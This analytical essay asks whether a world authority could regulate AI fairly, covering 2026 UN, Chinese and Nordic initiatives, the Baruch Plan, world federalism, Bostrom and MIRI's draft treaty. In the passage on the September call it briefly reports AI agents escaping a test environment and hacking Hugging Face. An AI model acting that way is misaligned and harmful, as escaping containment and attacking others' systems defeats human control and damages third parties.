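# Could a World Government Be Trusted to Regulate AI Fairly?

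## What a world authority over AI would be, and what exists in 2026

A world authority over AI would be a global body with binding power over how firms and governments develop and use artificial intelligence. It could be anything from a regulator with a single task, such as licensing the most powerful models, to a world government, meaning a single political authority able to make and enforce law over all states and people. Neither exists today. Calls for such a body have grown, mostly because of frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. A few companies in a few countries build these systems, but a failure or an attack can cause damage anywhere.

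Some of the debate is about future AI, either AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all economically useful tasks) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). The term "superintelligence" now causes some confusion because in September 2026 President Trump told the UN that the United States would call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* (2026), an opinion piece in The Indian Express, dismissed the change as a rhetorical gesture.

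Whether anyone could trust a world authority over AI is a separate question from whether the world needs one. An authority strong enough to stop a reckless developer could also protect a favoured one or shut out its rivals. Roughly speaking, some people want a strong central authority, some reject any such authority, and others would settle for limited agencies and coalitions of willing states. They often misunderstand each other because "a global body for AI" can mean anything from an annual conference to a police force.

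### From a forum to a world government

States usually create an international body by treaty, which sets the body's mandate, meaning its tasks and powers. Most international organisations are intergovernmental, so they act only as far as their member governments agree. A supranational body can make decisions that bind member states even when some of them object.

The weakest form is a forum, where governments meet, exchange information and perhaps issue a statement. A forum cannot give orders or punish anyone, though governments may find it awkward to break promises they made in front of their peers. The UN General Assembly works largely this way, since most of its resolutions are recommendations.

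A standard-setter goes a little further and writes technical rules, for example on how to test a model for dangerous abilities or what a safety report should contain. Firms and states choose whether to adopt the rules. The standard-setter cannot penalize those that don't, but its rules can become binding when a government copies them into law or a large customer requires them in contracts.

An inspectorate can require access to places and records, within the limits of a treaty its members have agreed to. For AI, this might mean access to data centres, logs of large training runs and the models themselves. Its inspectors check whether states and firms keep to agreed rules. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. When the IAEA finds a breach, its board can report the state to the UN Security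 Council. The agency can also withdraw technical help from the state or suspend its rights as a member, but these penalties are slight, and it cannot fine a company.

A supranational regulator could make new rules by vote and apply them to members that voted against them. It could also act on companies directly by refusing licences, ordering developers to withdraw models, and imposing fines. The European Union comes closest, within its own territory. Such a regulator would still rely on national courts and police to collect fines or switch off machines, so a state that refused to cooperate could obstruct enforcement.

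A world government could legislate on any subject, raise taxes, and arrest a chief executive or a minister who disobeyed. It could punish people, firms and whole provinces of formerly independent states. A firm or citizen with a complaint would have no other jurisdiction to move to and no other government to ask for help.

Only the inspectorate and the two forms above it have binding power, so only they meet the definition of a world authority. The step from standard-setter to inspectorate is large, because states must give up the right to refuse entry to inspectors. The step from inspectorate to regulator is probably larger, because the body then regulates companies directly and a government can no longer block a rule simply by withholding its agreement.

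### An invented case: the licensing office

It is easy to confuse the different ways such a body could go wrong. Suppose a treaty creates a World AI Licensing Office, and firms need its licence to release any model above a certain size. The following happens in its first year.

Corruption is the use of public office for private gain. For example, an inspector might find in testing that a model gives usable help with a cyberattack, but accept money from the developer to record a pass.

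The office also needs a detailed rule on how to run its tests. It has few engineers, so the largest developer offers a draft, and the office adopts it almost word for word. The test needs equipment that only the largest developer owns, so smaller rivals have to wait a year for their licences. Although no money has changed hands, this is company capture, in which firms steer their regulator away from the public interest and towards their own.

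Then a powerful member state privately tells the office that it will stop paying its contribution unless its leading AI company gets a waiver. The treaty gives that state one vote, like every other member, but the company gets the waiver. This is state capture, in which one or a few states have more influence over the body than its rules give them.

Finally, the office refuses a licence to a small firm in a small country. Its letter gives no reasons, and the treaty provides no court or panel to hear an appeal. The refusal may well be correct, but the firm has no way to hold the office to account. Accountability is the power of others to demand reasons from an authority, judge its conduct and impose a penalty.

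These failures need different remedies. The bribe breaks the office's own rules, and auditors or prosecutors can look for it. The rule drafted by a company may not break any of them. Companies often know the most about their own technology and can write good rules, so a company's authorship is a warning sign, but the real test is whose interest the rule serves. If the treaty had given the powerful state half the votes, and the state had won its waiver in an open ballot, it would have used only the influence the treaty gave it. Other members could still call the result unfair, but they would be objecting to the treaty. The lack of an appeal does harm of its own, and it also makes the bribe, the slanted rule and the private threat harder to discover.

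Fair regulation here means that rules apply equally to all states and firms, and that everyone bound by the rules has a say in making them. An authority could meet one condition without the other. It might apply its rules consistently even though three rich countries wrote them all, or it might consult the whole world and then exempt its largest funder.

"Trusted" also has several meanings. It can mean that a body is likely to act well, which can be judged from its incentives, its staff and the record of similar bodies. It can mean that others are able to correct the body when it acts badly, through courts, audits, published reasons and a way to dismiss its head. Or it can mean that the public believes in the body, which opinion surveys can measure. Public belief is poor evidence of good conduct. The licensing office might have wide public confidence precisely because nobody outside has seen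 the waiver, while a scrupulous office might have none, perhaps because a government that dislikes its decisions keeps attacking it. Still, an authority that nobody believes in will struggle to get its orders obeyed.

### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

As of late November 2026, no global body can compel an AI developer to test a model, admit an inspector or delay a release. Such powers exist only at the national level or, in the EU, at the regional level. The United States, where several of the leading developers are based, has chosen to use few of its own. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

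At least one treaty on AI exists: the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. In June 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that the EU join it (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). A convention of this sort puts duties on the states that join, but it doesn't create an office that could give orders to a laboratory.

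In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A late draft of their founding text, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), excluded military matters from the work of both. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It gathers evidence and presented its first report in July 2026. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising the panel's work, according to Tanner and colleagues. This may help the panel keep the confidence of governments that disagree with one another. It also places the panel below even a standard-setter in the range of forms, because the panel does not propose rules.

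According to the panel, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has roughly 15%. An authority that neither country joined would therefore oversee about a tenth of that computing power.

The Global Dialogue is a discussion forum. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 UN member states entitled to a seat alongside companies, academics and civil society. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* (2026). The Dialogue therefore helps with one half of fair regulation, having a say in the rules, although no such rules exist yet.

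The consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions, which revealed disagreement about the purpose of a global body. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, equipment and access. Most other groups put safety first. A regulator that focused on stopping dangerous models might disappoint many of the governments it answered to. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a three-year term.

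UN officials claim little more for these bodies. At a UN summit in Geneva that same week, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, described agreement among 193 states as "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, called binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the present political climate.

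The ITU does set standards. In March 2025 it adopted one for benchmarking foundation models, the large general models on which many AI products rest, and it is turning that standard into a working test system. A state-backed Chinese academy leads a related effort to develop shared evaluation methods. Stokel-Walker points out that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe, so test standards carry influence even though the ITU cannot require any firm to run the tests.

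The ITU also helped launch an AI for Good Global Commission in July, with about 44 members. They include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies. The American and Chinese governments are absent, and so are civil society groups, which protested in an open letter. The commission, which also cannot make rules, is meant to widen access to AI and build trust in it.

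### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to a notice from Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

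China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. Three days later, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the agreement had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify it, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia has since accepted the agreement too. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but gives the same date for the Russian decree that accepted it, so it is unclear whether WAICO yet exists in law.

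Published descriptions of WAICO suggest something much milder than the regulator its name implies. The agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Klerk.ru lists its tasks as exchanging experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, and conducting joint research and education. A Kazakh government notice, which Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* (2026) reproduced before the signing, also lists common approaches to governance and standards, for civilian AI only. The Chinese foreign ministry stresses practical help for developing countries.

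None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect a data centre, license a model or fine a developer. On that evidence, WAICO is a forum and an aid programme, and perhaps a standard-setter. Such a body can still matter, because dozens of countries might train their officials in Shanghai and adopt the test methods taught there without being ordered to.

Membership does not seem to commit a state to one side, either. Kazakhstan signed the Shanghai agreement weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, and in September its president endorsed the Nordic initiative described next. A country can probably join all three because none yet requires much of its members.

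### The September call and the Bridgetown summit

On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a joint statement, which appears on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 22 initial signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. India did not sign either. By November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* (2026).

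The signatories had in mind an incident in July, when a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. In the statement, they call on companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urge UN members to explore a new institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

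The call asks for a standard-setter and a forum, with the beginnings of an inspectorate. The signatories do not ask for a body that could forbid a release. They ask companies to make testing mandatory but do not say who would impose the requirement. As Hindustan Times points out, the call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* (2026) reports that Stubb prefers something like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN label.

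Two days after the launch, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of frontier AI. The venue was significant because the Council is the UN organ whose decisions can bind every member state, but the meeting was only a briefing. A binding decision would need a resolution, which any of the five permanent members can veto. One of them, the United States, told the Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

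The UN has been slow to turn talks into binding rules before. UN experts began work on norms for state conduct in cyberspace in 2004 and produced eleven of them in 2015. According to the commentary in The Indian Express, the norms are still voluntary and attacks on critical infrastructure continue. Its author, a defence and technology adviser, wants a few binding duties for AI from the start, including independent tests for models above a set level of computing power, advance notice of large training runs, and a proven ability to withdraw a model that behaves dangerously. Governments have not agreed to any of these duties globally.

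The most recent step is the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November 2026. There, Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, which he wants within a year. It would combine safety tests, standards and transparency with independent checks on advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he spoke of "credible, independent oversight", but he also said that he did not want one model for every country. Gill had already explained that the framework would give countries a structure on which to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or a regulation.

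The closing declaration was a political appeal. It included no firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the proposal and the deadline.

Two leaders at Bridgetown made stronger proposals, neither of which needs a world authority. President Emmanuel Macron of France said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles before entering a market (dpa-AFX, 2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no voice in the rules that affect them. She wants an off switch as a condition of purchase, so that her government could cut off a model in an emergency, and she thinks a laboratory should pay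 if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. Both proposals rely on the control governments already have over their own markets. A bloc the size of the EU could probably enforce such terms, but a developer might choose not to sell in Barbados.

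## The case for a central world authority

The argument for a central authority usually begins with harm that crosses borders. A company can train a model in Silicon Valley and have users in Nairobi within seconds, so a country with careful rules can still be harmed by a model built under careless ones. The legal scholar Jianyun Huang makes this point in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), and adds that developers tend to move where the rules are weakest. He wants a treaty body with binding safety standards, which would be much stronger than WAICO, the body 29 countries had signed up to days earlier.

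Restraint by most countries may not be enough, because a single country that keeps developing AI can undo it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the two countries paused together and left everyone else free, the paper estimates, the pause might last a couple of years. MIRI is an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

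Voluntary promises have a similar weakness. A company that holds back a model loses customers to its rivals. Companies sometimes hold back anyway, but their decisions don't bind anyone else. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, notes in a June 2026 essay for Persuasion that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release that April because the model could carry out cyberattacks.

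Supporters conclude that binding power has to sit above states. Cross-border harm alone doesn't justify this, since governments handle many cross-border problems by ordinary treaty and put up with some cheating. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it, and the world has lived with all four having nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think it could not live with even one superintelligence built outside an agreement, which they compare to a mass thermonuclear exchange. So the case for a central authority is strongest for the most extreme dangers and much weaker for problems like biased hiring software, where one defecting country does limited damage to the rest.

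These arguments are about whether the world needs a central authority. Trusting one also requires believing that a well-designed constitution can prevent the abuse of even this much power. The main proposals since 1946 have relied on that belief to very different degrees.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a central authority over a dangerous technology in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The plan began as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a group of experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department that March. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the group believed that inspections alone could not control atomic energy. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every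 plant that could contribute to a bomb. States would keep peaceful reactors under licence.

The report also proposed spreading the Authority's plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would gain a large advantage.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. It left more of the mining and refining to private industry but kept the dangerous activities under international ownership. The reasoning in his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), is still relevant to AI. If only the Authority may run dangerous plants, any other such plant is plainly a violation, and inspectors do not have to guess at anyone's intentions. Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic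 research, because a body that knew less than the people it supervised would fail to recognise misuse. An AI regulator that knew less than the developers it supervised would have the same difficulty.

Baruch's most controversial demand was that the permanent members of the Security Council give up their power to veto penalties. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. His audience applauded the speech, but according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

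The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied five days later with a plan that reversed Baruch's order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing bombs within three months, each country would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would stay. On 30 December the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces the New York Herald Tribune's account). Baruch's plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *International Control* says it was a dead letter by early 1947.

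Zaidi and Dafoe describe the failure as "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's own papers. Many American officials were equally unwilling to give up their bombs and expected to keep the monopoly for years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

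The order of steps in Baruch's plan was another obstacle. The plan called for a survey of Soviet uranium first, and the United States would give up its bombs only later. Washington could therefore have learned Soviet secrets and then walked away, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto. Inspection posed a further problem that better drafting might not have solved, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet facilities to a potential enemy.

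The formal veto probably mattered less than Baruch thought. Critics at the time, including Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the UN's voting rules.

The Authority never opened, so nobody can tell whether it would have stayed honest. Baruch wanted a charter that set out its powers and limits, and staff chosen for competence and from many countries, but his speech described no court or other body that could overrule it. He worried much more about states cheating than about the Authority itself. A ten-to-nothing vote on an American plan is unlikely to have persuaded Moscow that the new body would be neutral.

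AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology was in several ways. Governments owned nuclear technology in 1946, whereas private companies now develop most AI. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that AI is already in use across the world economy and is harder to verify. They treat the 1946 episode as a single case that does not show every such plan must fail.

### The world federalists

World federalists thought a treaty on atomic energy was too small a remedy. They wanted a world government to handle a limited set of common problems, above all war, and leave everything else to nations. They also wanted world law to apply to individuals, because a federal government can arrest the person responsible for an offence, while a league of states can punish a disobedient member only by sanctions or war, which mostly hurt people who had no part in it. WFM-Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* quotes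 the federalist aim of "direct jurisdiction over the individual", limited to matters within the world government's authority.

The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn worked out the idea in the most detail in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), which rewrote the UN Charter. States would disarm completely, leaving a world police as the only military force. The General Assembly, which gives every country one vote, would instead distribute votes according to population. An Executive Council would replace the Security Council. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would be permanent members, but no member would have a veto.

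Clark and Sohn thought the Assembly should have power to make law only if its representation was fair. *World Parliamentary Assembly* quotes them as saying that they held "no dogmatic views" on the exact formula, provided that the change was radical and equitable. Even with fair representation, they wanted the Assembly's legislative powers to be "carefully limited". Baruch had tried to make the authority effective by removing the veto. Clark and Sohn removed it too, but they also changed who had a say in the decisions.

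Later proposals have followed the same pattern. TRANSCEND's *The Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* proposes letting the General Assembly pass binding laws on security, peace and the global environment. A revised Charter would list each of these powers and those left to the states. The Global Challenges Foundation's *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018) proposes two chambers, one for governments and one for citizens. It suggests starting with an advisory parliamentary assembly, which a simple majority of the General Assembly could create without amending the Charter.

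These plans explain fairly fully who would oversee a world authority, but no group of major powers has come close to adopting one. *The Politics of World Federation* treats the federation as a popular movement that has to win in domestic politics, on the principle that the people are sovereign and governments are only their agents. That is a better basis for trust than a bargain among diplomats. But it also means supporters must win over the public in most large countries, which could take generations, and people who fear superintelligence do not believe they have that long.

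### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in 2019. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. So far most of the balls have been good or mixed, but one day someone may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His best-known example is a hypothetical world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not stop people from getting these materials, and a tiny share of the population could wreck city after city.

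The vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology will almost certainly destroy civilisation unless the world changes how it is governed. Bostrom's definition, quoted in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, refers to two weaknesses of the present order. Governments have limited ability to stop their citizens before they do harm, and the world has limited ability to make states cooperate when they could gain by cheating.

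The two weaknesses call for different remedies, which matters for AI. If the danger came from states racing each other, surveillance of citizens would not help much, because a government can control everyone inside its borders and still take part in the race. For this kind of danger, Bostrom wants effective global governance, which could forbid all states from using the technology destructively. If any individual could cause the disaster, however, every country would need intense policing, and one country that refused on privacy grounds would endanger all the others.

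Frontier AI currently looks more like the race between states, since it needs thousands of costly chips in large data centres, but that could change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year, which would be a factor of more than 200 over five years. If the trend continued long enough, an authority that began by watching a few hundred buildings might later claim a reason to watch people's home computers. Scher and colleagues say they would not want that, which is one of their reasons for restricting research as well.

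Bostrom sketches a deliberately unpleasant version of what the policing might involve, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, software checks the feed for suspicious behaviour, and officers watch when it finds some. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output.

Bostrom does not recommend building such a system. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion or help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might also end for good, because nobody could try an alternative and show that it worked better. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves these dangers mostly undiscussed and says that any overall judgement must weigh them. He does not claim that the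 hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false (The Next Web, 2019).

His argument therefore gives a reason for global governance, though other reasons may outweigh it. It does little to show that such governance would be trustworthy, and his remark about capture is one of the better short statements of the opposite case.

### The agreement drafted by MIRI

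MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft agreement in November 2025. It aims to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely, while existing AI stays in use. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with exchanges of information.

The United States and China would lead the coalition. Other states would join to gain benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, or because of pressure such as sanctions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound by the agreement without being a party to it, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

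The central rule would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. This limit would have ruled out some models that existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly four times as many. A developer planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to report it in advance and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector. States would also forbid research that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Chip monitoring and penalties ranging up to military force would back these rules.

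An Executive Council would govern the coalition. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and might admit more. The Council acts only by consensus, so each member can block any decision. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body runs the system day to day under a Director-General. The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can dismiss them. The Director-General can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

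The draft contains checks on this power. Either leading country can veto the technical body. MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles also lists whistleblower protections, a review conference every three years, and a right to withdraw with a year's notice. A state that used force would have to explain its reasons publicly, and the Council would then review whether the action was necessary and proportionate.

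These checks mostly protect the United States and China from the technical body and from each other. The Council approves or rejects surprise inspections and serves as the "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. Since it needs consensus, an accused member could apparently block a finding against itself. Other countries can attend some meetings at the Council's invitation but cannot vote there, and only the Council can approve a fundamental amendment. The technical body may share summaries of its own model tests, but the details stay secret unless the Director-General considers their release necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. MIRI's summary mentions no independent court, and the article on training gives developers no right of appeal when an inspector refuses a training run.

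The draft does rather badly by the standard of fair regulation used here. Its limits on training apply to everyone, but two governments control the rules. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting where power lies, and say that fewer decision-makers make the agreement easier to adapt. They rely on rivalry as a safeguard, since each leading country will presumably watch for favours to the other. That could work well against an American attempt to exempt an American company, but it would not stop Washington and Beijing from agreeing on an exemption that suited both.

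They also concede that governments could misuse the draft's powers to track researchers and centralise computing. But they argue that the present course is worse, because it might leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people with almost no public oversight. This comparison is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away would see the new powers as a definite drawback with only a speculative benefit.

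### Forbidding compared with ruling

None of this would make the coalition a world government. A treaty that only forbids something gives states one shared duty, which they carry out under their own laws. It creates no general power to tax or legislate, and members can leave. Miotti argues for a ban of this sort, in which each country would prevent superintelligence at home and the group would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it elsewhere.

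A world authority that enforces a narrow prohibition ought to be easier to trust than one that distributes licences, computing power or money. Everyone can read the rule, and the people who apply it have few favours to sell, so companies have much less reason to court them.

Officials under MIRI's draft treaty would approve training runs, keep a list of permitted techniques and grant exceptions for medicine or self-driving cars. They could also expand the definition of "dangerous AI activities" as the technology changed, subject to the veto. Some of that flexibility is unavoidable, because a fixed limit would soon be out of date. But each judgement the treaty leaves to officials makes them more like regulators and adds to the power that needs to be checked.

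### From nation to world

The case for trusting a world authority relies on the experience of nations. Governments have armies, prisons and tax collectors, yet in many countries they obey the law most of the time. Supporters credit three arrangements for this. Separated powers mean that the people who write a rule do not decide who has broken it. A constitution that lists the government's purposes gives courts a reason to strike down anything outside the list. Federalism leaves matters such as schools and local police to governments that the centre cannot dismiss. Under similar arrangements, a world authority might have one chamber set the limits on AI training, a separate office run the tests and a court hear appeals, and none of them would have any authority over newspapers or elections.

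Size alone does not seem to rule out free government. Some object that the world is too big, but federalists reply that people once believed the same about nations. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that a republic naturally has only a small territory. James Madison argued in 1787, during the campaign for the American constitution, that one faction will find it hard to take over a large republic because it contains so many competing interests. The United States has since grown to more than 300 million people, and India, with over 1.4 billion people and many languages, governs itself as a federal democracy.

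Madison's reasoning requires many interests, none of them dominant, so it fits AI less well than it fits a continent of farmers and merchants. Because so much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, a world AI authority would be a federation in which two members owned nearly everything it regulated.

National constitutions also have a mixed record. Germany's Weimar Republic had courts, an elected parliament and federal states, but it became a dictatorship in 1933. Constitutions seem to hold where officials expect to be punished for ignoring a judge, usually by voters, parties or a free press. Hardly any such checks exist at the world level. Federalists might answer that political life develops around institutions once they have real power. That is a good reason to start with something like the advisory assembly, but not to give it an army immediately.

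A national government's opponents can flee abroad, foreign newspapers can print what it censors, and its citizens can see whether people live better elsewhere. A full world government would leave no other countries to provide these checks, which is part of why Immanuel Kant feared that one would become a despotism. An authority with power only over AI would avoid much of this danger, because independent states would still have their own courts, press and armies. Under Clark and Sohn's constitution, by contrast, the world police could enforce a ruling against any state, and no state would have the means to resist if the ruling were wrong.

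## The case against any world authority

Kant's fear of despotism is the oldest serious objection to a world authority. Later critics have added arguments that do not depend on it, so much of the opposing case would remain even if Kant's objection were answered well.

### Despotism or collapse

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant compared a league of independent states with a universal monarchy, in which one power outgrows its neighbours and absorbs them. He preferred the league, even though its members might still go to war. He thought laws lose force as the territory they cover grows, and that a "soulless despotism" over the whole world would eventually sink into anarchy. Kant did not explain how this would happen. Presumably a ruler weeks away from most of his subjects could count on little loyalty from them, so he would have to govern by force, and order would collapse when he could no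 longer do so.

Kant also thought that differences of language and religion would keep peoples apart. These differences give them pretexts for war, but he expected growing culture and trade to turn their rivalry into a stable peace. A balance between vigorous competitors would maintain that peace, unlike a despot's peace, which would stand on "the graveyard of freedom".

The American philosopher John Rawls adopted Kant's argument in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) and added little reasoning of his own. He defined world government as a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. He expected it to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions and peoples kept fighting for their independence.

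The usual reply is that both men had a unitary state in mind. Kant was describing a monarch who absorbs neighbouring states, and Rawls wrote central power into his definition. A federation with a short list of powers, like the one Clark and Sohn drafted, is a different proposal. Kant even wrote that reason favours a world republic, and that a league is the substitute states might accept. Scholars still disagree about how to reconcile this with his warnings.

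The reply deals with the texts more successfully than with the fear behind them. A federal constitution restrains the central government only while that government would face serious consequences for ignoring it. The Soviet constitution gave every republic the right to secede, but the republics could not use it in practice while Moscow controlled the party and the army. Britain could leave the European Union in 2020 partly because the EU had no army to stop it. Clark and Sohn's federation would have a world police force, which would put it closer to the Soviet case.

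Kant's premise about distance is also dated, though this does not entirely favour world government. A government can now send an order to any province in a second, which makes collapse less likely. But the same technology lets a ruler watch every province, so he needs less consent from the people who live there.

Rawls did not object to international bodies as such. He expected peoples to set up organisations to regulate their cooperation, and he thought a body like the United Nations might condemn unjust governments and, in grave cases, impose sanctions on them.

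### No exit and no rival

An article from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving to another country. The article supports globalisation, so its objection is not a nationalist one. It also warns that voters, who often know little about national politics, would know even less about world politics. One vote among several billion would almost never decide anything, so voters would have little reason to study the candidates. A family choosing a country to live in has a much better reason to study its options, because it gets what it chooses.

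People can also show what they think of their government by leaving the country. East Germany held no free elections, but more than two and a half million of its people moved to the West between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them.

Other countries can take in a regime's refugees, embarrass it, or defeat it, as the Allies defeated Nazi Germany. They can also try a different policy, so that everyone sees which one works. In spring 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about four weeks while the rest of Europe kept using it. Italians could see what they were missing, and regulators elsewhere could see whether their own citizens came to any harm. If the order had applied worldwide, neither comparison would have been possible.

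In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues that a world tyranny might last because it would have no rivals. Foreign armies ended Hitler's regime, but the Soviet Union and China changed after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over. To last, a regime must therefore control who comes next. In an excerpt from the chapter posted on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan explains why rivals make this difficult. A totalitarian state that shuts out the world falls dangerously behind in technology and weapons. If it opens up enough to compete, its future leaders learn how people live elsewhere, and some of them lose faith in the system.

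A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, and its future leaders would see no other societies outside it. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and that the technological danger is anything that helps a regime solve the succession problem, which AI might do.

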